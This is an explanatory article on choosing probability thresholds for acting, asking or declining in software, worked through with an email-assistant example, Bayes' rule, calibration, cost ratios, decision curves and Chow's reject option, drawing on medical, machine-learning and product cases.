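# Acting on Posterior Probabilities: Thresholds for Accepting, Asking and Rejecting in Software

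## Posterior probabilities, actions and the cost of mistakes

Much software has to act on guesses about what its users want. Suppose an email assistant reads an incoming message, "Could we talk on Thursday after lunch?", and computes a 75% chance that the user would like an appointment in the calendar. It can create the appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. The 75% is a posterior probability, which is the probability of a claim given the available evidence. The best action depends on both this probability and how much harm each possible mistake would do. Programs usually combine the two by using a threshold, a probability at which the best action changes.

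The example resembles an earlier real program called LookOut, which Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research built in the late 1990s on top of the Outlook mail program. Horvitz described it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut used the header, subject and body of the message on screen to compute the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule something. Depending on that probability, it waited, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to check. Gmail now has similar features. Google (2025) announced that an "Add to calendar" button would appear on phones when its Gemini model detects calendar-related content in an email. Google's *Use Help me schedule in Gmail to easily set up a meeting* (2026) describes another button, for users writing an email to arrange a time with several people.

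### From prior to posterior

Before it looks at the message, the assistant needs a starting figure, the prior probability. If one message in ten has led this user to make an appointment in the past, the prior is 10%. The arithmetic is easier with odds, the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. Here the odds are 10% to 90%, or 1 to 9.

The evidence is the wording of the message. What counts is how much more often such wording turns up when the user wants an appointment than when the user does not, and this number is the likelihood ratio. Say that it is 27. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out, then gives the new odds by a single multiplication:

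posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Twenty-seven times 1/9 is 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1. Three chances in four make 75%.

Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 messages, 100 are from users who want an appointment and 900 are from users who do not. Suppose wording of this kind occurs in 54% of the first group and 2% of the second, a ratio of 27. That makes 54 messages from the first group and 18 from the second. The assistant cannot tell these 72 messages apart by their wording, so the probability that the user wants an appointment is 54/72, or 75%.

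If the wording had occurred in 81% and 3% of the two groups, the counts would have been 81 and 27, and the answer would still have been 75%. DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby point out in a LessWrong article on odds that an update needs only the ratio of the two percentages, so nobody has to know how common the evidence is overall. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, according to the University of Dundee's *Updating odds*. "Kind regards" at the end of a message is probably an example.

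A likelihood ratio of 27 means odds of 27 to 1 that the user wants an appointment only if the prior odds are even. For someone who makes an appointment after every second message, the Thursday message does give odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. For someone who makes one after every hundredth message, it gives odds of 27 to 99, or about 21%. The prior therefore needs a sensible source, and training data are not always one. Horvitz's group first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. An even split is reasonable for training a program to distinguish the two kinds of message, but few people have an inbox like that, and a classifier that uses the even split as its prior will give probabilities that are too high until someone corrects them.

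### Belief, decision and outcome

The 75% is a belief, creating the appointment is a decision, and whether the user wanted it is an outcome. Programmers often fail to separate the three, both in their thinking and in their code.

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the widely used Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes the statistical problem of estimating the chance of rain tomorrow from the decision problem of whether to take an umbrella. The library has a separate function for each kind of problem. One returns probabilities and the other returns only a label, so a programmer who calls only the second accepts someone else's decision rule along with the model's probability estimates.

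Decision analysis judges a decision separately from its outcome. Ronald Howard of Stanford named the discipline in the 1960s and supervised Horvitz's doctorate in it, according to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026). If creating an appointment is the right choice at 75%, it will still turn out wrong one time in four. Poker players call judging a decision by its result "resulting", according to the Amstat News column *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026). Of the four combinations of good and bad decisions with good and bad outcomes, the column describes a bad decision that turns out well as the most damaging, because success teaches people to repeat it. For example, an assistant that sends out invitations on a 10% belief will sometimes please its user, even though the decision to send them was a bad one.

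People find this separation hard even when they agree with it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a well-known 1988 experiment with 692 participants. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of those who have it. The man or his physician chose to go ahead. Some participants then read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed, and all rated the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, although the decision and the information available when it was made were the same. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count in such a judgement, and their ratings showed the same pattern (1.71 against 0.96). The gap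 is large, but the experiment used a single medical story, and no group rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we cannot tell whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it. A software team that reads one angry complaint about an unwanted appointment is in much the same position as the participants who read that the operation had failed.

The remedy is to judge a rule over many cases. Good decisions don't guarantee good outcomes, but better decisions bring better outcomes on average, according to the Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality*. Twenty cases are too few. If the assistant creates appointments for 20 messages, each with a true 75% probability that the user wanted one, the number wanted will usually fall between 11 and 19, which hardly distinguishes 75% from 60% or 90%. With 2,000 such messages, the usual range is about 1,460 to 1,540. The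 program also has to log what it did and the probability it had at the time, so that people can later tell a bad rule from bad luck.

### Calibration and discrimination

Counting over many cases also shows whether a model's stated 75% is accurate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies: of the claims to which it gives 80%, about 80% are true. Suppose the assistant gave 80% to 50 messages last month. If users wanted an appointment in about 40 of those cases, the 80% was accurate. If they wanted one in only 30, or 60%, the model was overconfident in that range. There are several ways to measure such gaps, but all of them apply to groups of cases. The model would still be calibrated if an appointment was certain for 30 of the 50 messages and an even chance for the other 20, since users would want one in about 30 + 10 = 40 cases.

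Discrimination, a separate property from calibration, is how well a model's scores separate true cases from false ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values. A model can have either property without the other. If one message in ten calls for an appointment, an assistant that gives every message a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't separate those messages from the rest.

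Confidence estimates can separate better answers from worse ones and still mislead a designer who takes them at face value. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts) describes an image classifier that is right on 80% of one half of its images and 20% of the other half. A second model estimates how likely each answer is to be correct, and gives 90% for the first half and 70% for the second. These estimates are wrong, but a cut-off at 80% still separates the two halves perfectly. However, a designer who wants 80% accuracy and trusts the estimates sees that they average 80% across all the images, accepts every answer, and gets 50% accuracy.

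ADNEX, a medical model with good discrimination, estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Given a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour and another with a benign one, ADNEX has a 91% chance of giving the first the higher probability. They point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change this figure, but would make even a woman at extremely high risk appear to be in almost no danger.

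Discrimination limits how good the decisions can be, and calibration lets a designer set the threshold from the costs of mistakes alone, without first collecting cases with known answers.

### Two kinds of mistake and what they cost

When the assistant either acts or does nothing, there are four possible outcomes, and two of them are mistakes.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
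| Assistant creates one | correct | wrong action |
| Assistant does nothing | missed action | correct |

Statisticians call a wrong action a false positive and a missed action a false negative. The two seldom do equal harm. An unwanted appointment may take a few seconds to delete, or a client may turn up to an empty meeting room because of it. If the software misses an appointment, the user may have to spend a minute typing it in, or may miss the meeting.

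The expected cost of an option is its average cost over many cases with the same probability. It equals the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose correct outcomes cost nothing, a wrong action costs the user one minute and a missed action costs two. If the probability that the user wants the appointment is 75%, creating it has an expected cost of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 minutes. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 minutes, so the assistant should create the appointment.

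Now suppose that creating the appointment also sends invitations to other people, so that the user must spend ten minutes apologizing if the action is wrong. The expected time lost by acting rises to two and a half minutes, and doing nothing becomes the better choice, even though the belief is still 75%. Gmail's two buttons differ in the same way. An event that a user creates with "Add to calendar" includes no other guests, whereas "Help me schedule" automatically invites every guest, including people outside the company, once a recipient picks a time.

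Setting the cost of correct outcomes to zero is a convenience. Horvitz instead gives each of the four outcomes a value between 0 and 1. In his terms, when the user wants nothing, the cost of a wrong action is the value of leaving the user alone minus the value of interfering. When the user wants help, the cost of a missed action is the value of helping minus the value of doing nothing. Both methods lead to the same choice.

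A program can weigh consequences like these only while it still has the probability. Many programs round the probability to "true" or "false" before later steps use it. The 75% becomes "user wants an appointment", so the step that sends the invitations can't use the probability to decide whether sending them is worth the risk of ten minutes of apologies.

### Why 50% is not special

Picking the most probable answer can look like a way of doing without a threshold. With two possible answers it is a threshold rule like any other. The two probabilities add up to 100%, so the more probable answer is simply the one above 50%. The label function in scikit-learn works this way, with the 50% written into the code, and the library's own guide calls such built-in cut-offs "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". (With three or more answers the rule is looser still, since an answer can win with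 40% if its rivals have 35% and 25%.)

The rule's one merit is that it makes the fewest mistakes, but it ignores how much each mistake costs. Suppose the assistant receives 100 messages at 40% each, with the original costs of one minute for a wrong action and two for a missed one. If it follows the rule and does nothing, it makes 40 mistakes, which cost 80 minutes. If it creates an appointment every time, it makes 60 mistakes, which cost 60 minutes. Making the fewest mistakes guarantees the lowest cost only when both kinds of mistake cost the same, and there is no general reason to expect that.

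The best threshold can be far from 50%. In the scikit-learn guide, a model tuned to an insurance company's own measure of gain and loss had a best threshold of about 2%. For ADNEX, the choice is between advanced and conservative surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues say that a threshold of 10% probability of malignancy is often recommended. Using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, on the view that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Clinicians from different countries did not agree on a single threshold, and their discussions produced a range from 5% to 40%. A program that picked the more probable answer would recommend conservative surgery to a woman with a 45% chance of cancer, although every threshold in that range would indicate advanced surgery.

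## Deriving the threshold for acting from the costs

The email assistant could work out two expected costs afresh for every message, but it doesn't have to. As long as the costs of mistakes stay the same, it can compare each probability with a single threshold, the point at which creating the appointment and doing nothing are equally good on average. (Asking the user is a further option, which adds a second threshold.)

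### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the user wants an appointment, and let U stand for utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the user. The expected utilities of the two options are:

acting: p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)

doing nothing: p × U(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(nothing, unwanted)

Horvitz draws these as two straight lines on a graph, with p running from 0 to 1 along the bottom. At 0 doing nothing is better, at 1 acting is better, and the lines cross at the threshold, which he writes as p*. To find it, set the two expressions equal and collect the terms:

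p × [U(act, wanted) − U(nothing, wanted)] = (1 − p) × [U(nothing, unwanted) − U(act, unwanted)]

The bracket on the left is the cost of a missed action, M, and the bracket on the right is the cost of a wrong action, W. Then pM = (1 − p)W, which gives

p* = W / (W + M)

The threshold is the cost of a wrong action divided by the sum of the two costs.

In the version of the example where the assistant also sends out invitations, the user spends ten minutes apologizing after a wrong action. Suppose that after a missed action the user spends four minutes writing to everyone by hand. The threshold is then 10/14, or about 71%. At 75%, the user loses an average of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 minutes if the assistant acts and 0.75 × 4 = 3 minutes if it does nothing, so acting is slightly better. At 70%, the figures are 3 and 2.8 minutes, so doing nothing is better.

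The average gap between the two options is always (W + M) times the distance from p to the threshold, which here is 14 × 0.036, or about half a minute. Picking the worse option therefore does little harm on average when p is close to the threshold. With the same W and M, a program that acts at 20% loses an average of 7.2 minutes each time compared with not acting.

The formula needs both costs to be greater than zero, a requirement that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, calls "reasonableness". If an unwanted appointment did no harm, the assistant should create one for every message, whatever the probability. Elkan also points out that multiplying all four costs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every decision unchanged. The decision therefore depends on the four costs only through the ratio of W to M. A designer can count in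 minutes, euros or points on a scale of annoyance, provided that both costs are in the same unit.

A more common mistake is to count one cost twice. The four minutes that the assistant saves by acting correctly are the same four minutes that the user loses if it does nothing. A designer who counts them as both a benefit of acting and a cost of not acting gets M = 8 and a threshold of 56%. Elkan advises measuring every outcome as a gain or loss from one fixed starting point, the situation before the decision.

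### One formula in several fields

The rule appeared first in medicine. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer used it to work out how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm, if no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(H + B), the same formula as before. Horvitz derived it for interfaces in 1999, and Elkan for machine learning in 2001. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses it to decide whether a factory process is good enough to approve. If a false approval costs nine times as much as a false rejection, the rule allows approval only when the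 probability of a bad process is at most 10%.

Doctors have not widely adopted the model. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors used in practice. They suggest that people often applied the model to the wrong kind of problem, where the "disease" is the event that the treatment should prevent, and that the model left out how patients weigh benefits against harms.

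The threshold can depend heavily on the patient's values. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of those who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug worked twice as well, the threshold would be 5%. Djulbegovic's group adds a multiplier for the patient's values. With this multiplier, a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as the heart attack would have a threshold of 20% for the original drug.

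### From cost ratio to threshold and back

The table gives the threshold for a range of cost ratios, with the choice that follows for a message at 75%.

| Cost of a wrong action : cost of a missed action | Threshold | Assistant at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 19 | 5% | acts |
| 1 : 9 | 10% | acts |
| 1 : 3 | 25% | acts |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | acts |
| 5 : 2 (the example) | 71% | acts |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | either |
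| 9 : 1 | 90% | does nothing |
| 19 : 1 | 95% | does nothing |
| 99 : 1 | 99% | does nothing |

The same increase in the threshold corresponds to a larger change in the cost ratio when the threshold is already high. Going from 50% to 59% raises the ratio from 1 to about 1.4, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 9 to 99.

The table can also be read from right to left, because any threshold t implies a cost ratio of t to 1 − t, even if whoever chose it had no costs in mind. A designer who sets the threshold at 90% "to be on the safe side" is treating an unwanted appointment as nine times as bad as a missed one. The designer may well want a different number after learning this. LookOut let its users set thresholds directly, and Horvitz remarks that such thresholds still rest on implicit utilities.

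The same inference works for a system whose threshold nobody chose. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers measured the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o in its answers to multiple-choice questions. They then let it decline to answer, without telling it how confident it should be before answering. Over 1,000 trials, it was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. This implies that a wrong answer is about 3.3 times as bad as withholding a right one. The estimate is rough, because the threshold is uncertain by ten percentage points either way, which allows any ratio from about 2 to nearly 7, and the change from answering to declining was gradual. Still, a company that builds on such a model adopts a ratio of this kind, which may not suit its users.

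### When the costs change

The same mistake can do more harm at one moment than at another, so the threshold should not be fixed. Horvitz gives three examples. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the threshold should rise. It does less harm on a large screen, where a needless calendar window covers less of the user's work, so the threshold can fall. Going without help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold should fall then too. Being busy can therefore raise the threshold, if the user is concentrating, or lower it, if the user is in a hurry. If deep concentration raises W in the example from 10 to 16 minutes, the threshold rises to 80% and the assistant should no longer act at 75%. If haste raises M from 4 to 8 minutes instead, the threshold falls to 56%.

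An undo button lowers W. Suppose the assistant delays sending the invitations and shows a button that cancels them, so that stopping an unwanted one takes a minute. The threshold then falls from 71% to 1/5, or 20%, but only if users notice the button in time. If half of the unwanted invitations go out anyway, W averages 5.5 minutes and the threshold is 58%.

Sometimes the costs vary from case to case, and the program can calculate them. In Elkan's example, a bank has to approve or refuse credit card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment loses the bank its 2% earnings on the sale and annoys the customer, which he counts as a $20 cost. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the whole amount and the benefits of stopping a fraud, which he also values at $20. For a $100 payment, W is $22 and M is $120, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For a $1,000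 payment, the costs are $40 and $1,020, and the threshold is just under 4%. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment even if it is 95% likely to be legitimate. The dollar figures are only illustrative, but no single threshold could handle both payments well.

### Thresholds inside grades and rewards

A designer can also build the cost ratio into the scores a model learns from, without writing a threshold into the program. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A wrong answer then scores no worse than "I don't know", so W and the threshold are both zero, and the best policy is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

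"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty equals W/M, where M is the one point lost by not giving a correct answer. It is one point for t = 50% and nine for t = 90%. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the expected score is positive once p exceeds about 67%.) Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, so the new element is telling the model the threshold. A single model that knows t can adapt and do well under every penalty, whereas if t is hidden, a cautious model scores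 better under some penalties and a model that answers more readily scores better under others.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this by averaging the reward over all possible thresholds. The model states a probability p with its answer, and the averaged reward is 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being correct. The expected reward is 0.5625 if the model states 75%, 0.54 if it states 90%, and 0.50 if it states 50%. Stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward because it leads to the right choice at every threshold.

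Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has built a threshold into a product this way. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so it is worth showing only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

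The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer to reject. Cursor does not report how much of this came from the reward and how much from other improvements to the model.

Jackson and colleagues contrast their method with one that the programmer Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. Copilot computed a separate score for each suggestion and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor guesses that the score was the chance of acceptance. If so, the 15% threshold amounts to treating a missed good suggestion as nearly six times as bad as an unwanted one. A separate filter is easier to adjust, because its designers can change the 15% in a moment, while a threshold that a model has learned from rewards changes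 only with more training.

### Costs that nobody knows or agrees on

This approach requires values for W and M, which often nobody can supply. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction, notes that their ratio is typically subjective and varies from one clinician or patient to the next. Kalai's group says that penalties would ideally reflect the real-world harm of errors, but considers this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. The group accepts somewhat arbitrary thresholds, as long as the instructions state them.

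A rough idea of the ratio is often enough, though. To decide about a message at 75%, the designer only has to know whether a wrong action is more or less than three times as bad as a missed one. Suppose one team member thinks an unwanted appointment is half as bad as a missed one, and another thinks it is twice as bad. Their thresholds are 33% and 67%. They disagree only about messages between those two figures, so they could count those messages before arguing any further.

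Setting the threshold is harder when the costs fall on other people. An unwanted invitation wastes the time of everyone who receives it. If five guests lose two minutes each, W rises from 10 to 20 minutes and the threshold from 71% to 83%, so the assistant should not send invitations at 75%. The guests are not the software company's customers and will probably never complain to it, so a designer who estimates costs from user feedback will set the threshold too low. Whether a guest's minute should count for as much as the user's is a moral question that the formula cannot settle. Philosophers of science had a well-known argument in the 1950s about who should answer such questions.

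### Rudner, Jeffrey and who should decide

Richard Rudner argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't leave such questions to others. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their work, he reasons, and no evidence proves a hypothesis completely. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner adds that it would be instructive to know what probability the Manhattan Project scientists required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow.

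Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let society decide what to do about it. He answered that reporting a probability of 75% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 75%, which also takes a value judgement.

Richard Jeffrey defended the reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is safe does not specify what the vaccine is for. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, one of the two may get the wrong answer. Always applying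 the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone whose problem is less serious. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each compare it with their own threshold.

Jeffrey answered the regress by saying that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. He still counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that there was no satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Steele later granted, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defended a stronger version of it for scientists who advise policy makers.

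Jeffrey's advice is easier to follow in software than it was in science, because one part of a program can easily pass a probability to several others, and each can apply its own threshold. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure about a message. If, as before, a wrong private calendar entry loses one minute and a missed one loses two, the threshold for adding the entry is 33%. The assistant should therefore add it, but should not send invitations, which have a threshold of 71%.

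Rudner's objection still matters in practice. The people who build the model have to decide whether its 60% is reliable enough to use, and they can't decide well without some idea of what the probabilities are for. It is reasonable to demand more testing of a model that sends invitations than of one that highlights dates.

### Comparing rules over a range of thresholds

If users differ in their costs, or the designers can't agree on them, it is still possible to compare two rules at every threshold that a sensible person might choose. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way of doing this for medical prediction models. They wanted a measure that took account of clinical consequences, as accuracy does not, but needed no data beyond those used for testing the model. Their measure is the net benefit. In the terms of the email example, it is

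net benefit = (right actions − wrong actions × t/(1 − t)) / number of cases

The factor t/(1 − t) is the cost ratio that the threshold implies, so each wrong action cancels out t/(1 − t) correct ones. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces this idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who added up the profit from correct positive predictions and subtracted the loss from false ones.

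In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 messages come from users who want an appointment. A narrow rule, which acts only on messages worded like the Thursday one, produces 54 right actions and 18 wrong ones. Suppose a broad rule, which acts on every message that mentions a day or a time, produces 80 right actions and 90 wrong ones. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 messages for each rule and for acting on every message. Never acting always has a net benefit of zero.

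| Threshold | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Always act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54 | 78 | 82 |
| 10% | 52 | 70 | 0 |
| 33% | 45 | 35 | −350 |
| 71% | 9 | −145 | −2,150 |
| 83% | −36 | −370 | −4,400 |

A score of 45 means the rule does as much good as 45 wanted appointments with no unwanted ones. A decision curve plots these scores against the threshold. Here the broad rule is best at thresholds from about 2% to 27%, and the narrow rule is best from there to 75%. A team whose members favour thresholds anywhere from 33% to 67% can therefore choose the narrow rule without settling their disagreement. Above 75% the assistant should never act, because even the strongest evidence in the wording makes an appointment only 75% probable.

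Vickers and colleagues work through an invented study of men whose blood test suggests possible prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a dangerous form. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a risk threshold of 10%. A father of young children may want a lower threshold, and a patient who dislikes invasive procedures a higher one. They plot thresholds only up to 20%, since they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk than that before having a biopsy. A model that predicts the risk does better than giving everyone a biopsy over nearly all of this range, and worse only below 2% or 3%. At 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any dangerous cancers.

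The range of thresholds needs to be justified, or a researcher could pick the ones at which a favourite model wins. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, a 2026 study of bleeding after tonsil removal, tests thresholds from 5% to 20%. The lower end is above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%, and the upper end is below the point at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. A curve also assumes that everyone at a given threshold has the same costs. If an assistant serves both salespeople, who dread missing a client, and programmers, who dread interruptions, each group needs its own range and perhaps its own rule.

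*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) averages the losses over all cost ratios for two models on one data set. With the threshold fixed at 50%, the average losses were 0.510 and 0.375. Moving the threshold with the costs, as the formula requires, reduced them by more than a third, to 0.328 and 0.231. For the model with the higher loss, a method that used only the order of its scores and ignored their values reduced the loss further, to 0.188. W/(W + M) is the best threshold if the probabilities are calibrated, but a threshold fitted to data may work better if they are not.

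## Adding a third choice: asking, waiting or declining

The email assistant has so far had two options, creating an appointment or doing nothing. If it can also ask the user, it needs two thresholds. Take the version that sends out invitations, where a wrong action costs ten minutes and a missed action four, and suppose that the user needs one minute to read and answer a question. If the user always answers correctly, the assistant then does the right thing, so the expected costs in minutes are:

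acting: 10 × (1 − p)

doing nothing: 4 × p

asking: 1

Asking is better than doing nothing when 4p > 1, or when the probability is above 25%. It is better than acting when 10 × (1 − p) > 1, or when the probability is below 90%. The assistant should therefore do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 90%, and act above 90%. At 75%, acting loses an average of 2.5 minutes, doing nothing loses 3 and asking loses 1, so the assistant should ask. The earlier threshold of 71% no longer matters because it lies inside the range where asking is best.

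If Q is the loss from asking a question, the lower threshold is Q/M and the upper one is 1 − Q/W, so each depends on only one kind of mistake. If the designers also count the ten minutes in total that five guests lose over an unwanted invitation, W doubles to 20 and the upper threshold rises to 95%, but the lower one stays at 25%.

| Cost of a question (minutes) | Do nothing below | Act above | Assistant at 75% |
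|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 95% | asks |
| 1 | 25% | 90% | asks |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | asks |
| 2.5 | 62.5% | 75% | asks or acts |
| 3 | 71% | 71% | acts |

The ask range disappears when the two thresholds meet, at Q = WM/(W + M). Here that is 40/14, or about 2.9 minutes. If Q is higher than this, the assistant should never ask, and the single threshold of 71% applies again.

The harm done by asking may depend on the answer. Horvitz gives asking two utilities, one for users who want help and one for users who don't. Someone who wanted the appointment loses only a moment, while someone who didn't has been interrupted for nothing. If the user loses half a minute to the question when they want an appointment and two minutes when they don't, the ask range moves up to between 36% and 94%. The harm also depends on when the question comes. Horvitz's group recorded how long people spent on a message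 before they opened the calendar, and LookOut used this to time its offers, waiting longer after longer messages. If such a delay cuts the time lost to a question from one minute to half a minute, the ask range widens to between 12.5% and 95%.

### What an answer is worth

Decision analysts call this calculating the value of information. Without an answer, the assistant's best choice at 75% is to act, with an expected loss of 2.5 minutes. A correct answer reduces that loss to zero, so it is worth 2.5 minutes, and the assistant should ask if asking takes less time than that. In general, a program should ask when the expected loss from its best unaided choice exceeds the loss from asking.

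The user's answer is most valuable at a probability of 71%, where acting and doing nothing each lose about 2.9 minutes on average. As the previous section showed, choosing the worse of the two does little harm near this threshold, but only because both are about equally bad there. That is also why it is useful to find out what the user wants.

Users sometimes misread a question or click the wrong button. Suppose that they answer wrongly 5% of the time, whether or not they want an appointment, and that the assistant follows the answer. The expected cost of asking is then

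1 + 0.05 × 4p + 0.05 × 10 × (1 − p) = 1.5 − 0.3p

Setting this equal to 4p gives a lower threshold of about 35%, and setting it equal to 10 × (1 − p) gives an upper threshold of about 88%. At 75%, asking now loses about 1.3 minutes on average and is still the best choice. If users answered wrongly a third of the time, a one-minute question would not be worth asking at any probability. If a user approves everything out of habit, asking has the same result as acting but takes a minute longer.

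An answer has no value if it can't change what the program does. An answer that is right 95% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 19. If the assistant starts with a probability of 99% and the user says no, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84%. If the only remaining choices are to act or do nothing, the assistant should still send the invitations. Few users would accept being asked and then overruled, so the assistant should not ask. In this example, an answer with this reliability can't change the decision if the initial probability is above about 98% or below about 12%.

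### Chow's reject option

Some programs, such as one that forwards messages to the right department of a company, choose among many answers and can pass a difficult case to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for this kind of problem. In that paper, which is about pattern recognition, to "reject" a case means to decline to decide it, not to answer no.

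Let m be the probability of the most probable answer, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review by a person. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − m) × E, so the program should accept it only if

m > 1 − R/E

If sending a message to the wrong department wastes ten minutes and a clerk needs one minute to read it, the threshold for forwarding it automatically is 90%. Automatically forwarding a message that is 85% likely to belong to the billing department would waste 1.5 minutes on average, so the clerk should see it. This threshold is correct only if the clerk is always right. If the clerk sends 5% of messages to the wrong department, a review takes 1.5 minutes on average, including the time wasted by those errors, and the threshold falls to 85%.

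Later papers usually set the cost of an error to 1 and write c for the cost of a review. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form, with a c that may differ from case to case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that with only two possible answers, the program answers yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no when it is below c, and asks for a review in between. If c is 0.2, the program decides by itself above 80% and below 20%. The email formulas give the same thresholds when W and M are equal. In the email example they are unequal, so the ask range is not centred on 50%. When some errors cost more than others, the program has to compare the expected cost of each answer with the cost of a review, because comparing the top probability with a single number no longer works.

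*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* also points out that the program doesn't need exact probabilities to follow the rule. With c at 0.2, a probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%. So a model only needs to learn which side of each threshold a case falls on. But if the cost of a review changes, what the model has learned isn't enough to work out the new decisions.

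A higher threshold prevents errors but lowers the coverage, the share of cases that the program decides by itself. Suppose that raising it from 80% to 90% sends the clerk another 100 messages, with an average probability of 85%. The program would have got about 15 of them wrong, losing 150 minutes. The clerk handles all 100 in 100 minutes, so the higher threshold saves about 50 minutes. Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of declined cases changes with the threshold. The designer needs accurate probabilities for this, but not the correct answers.

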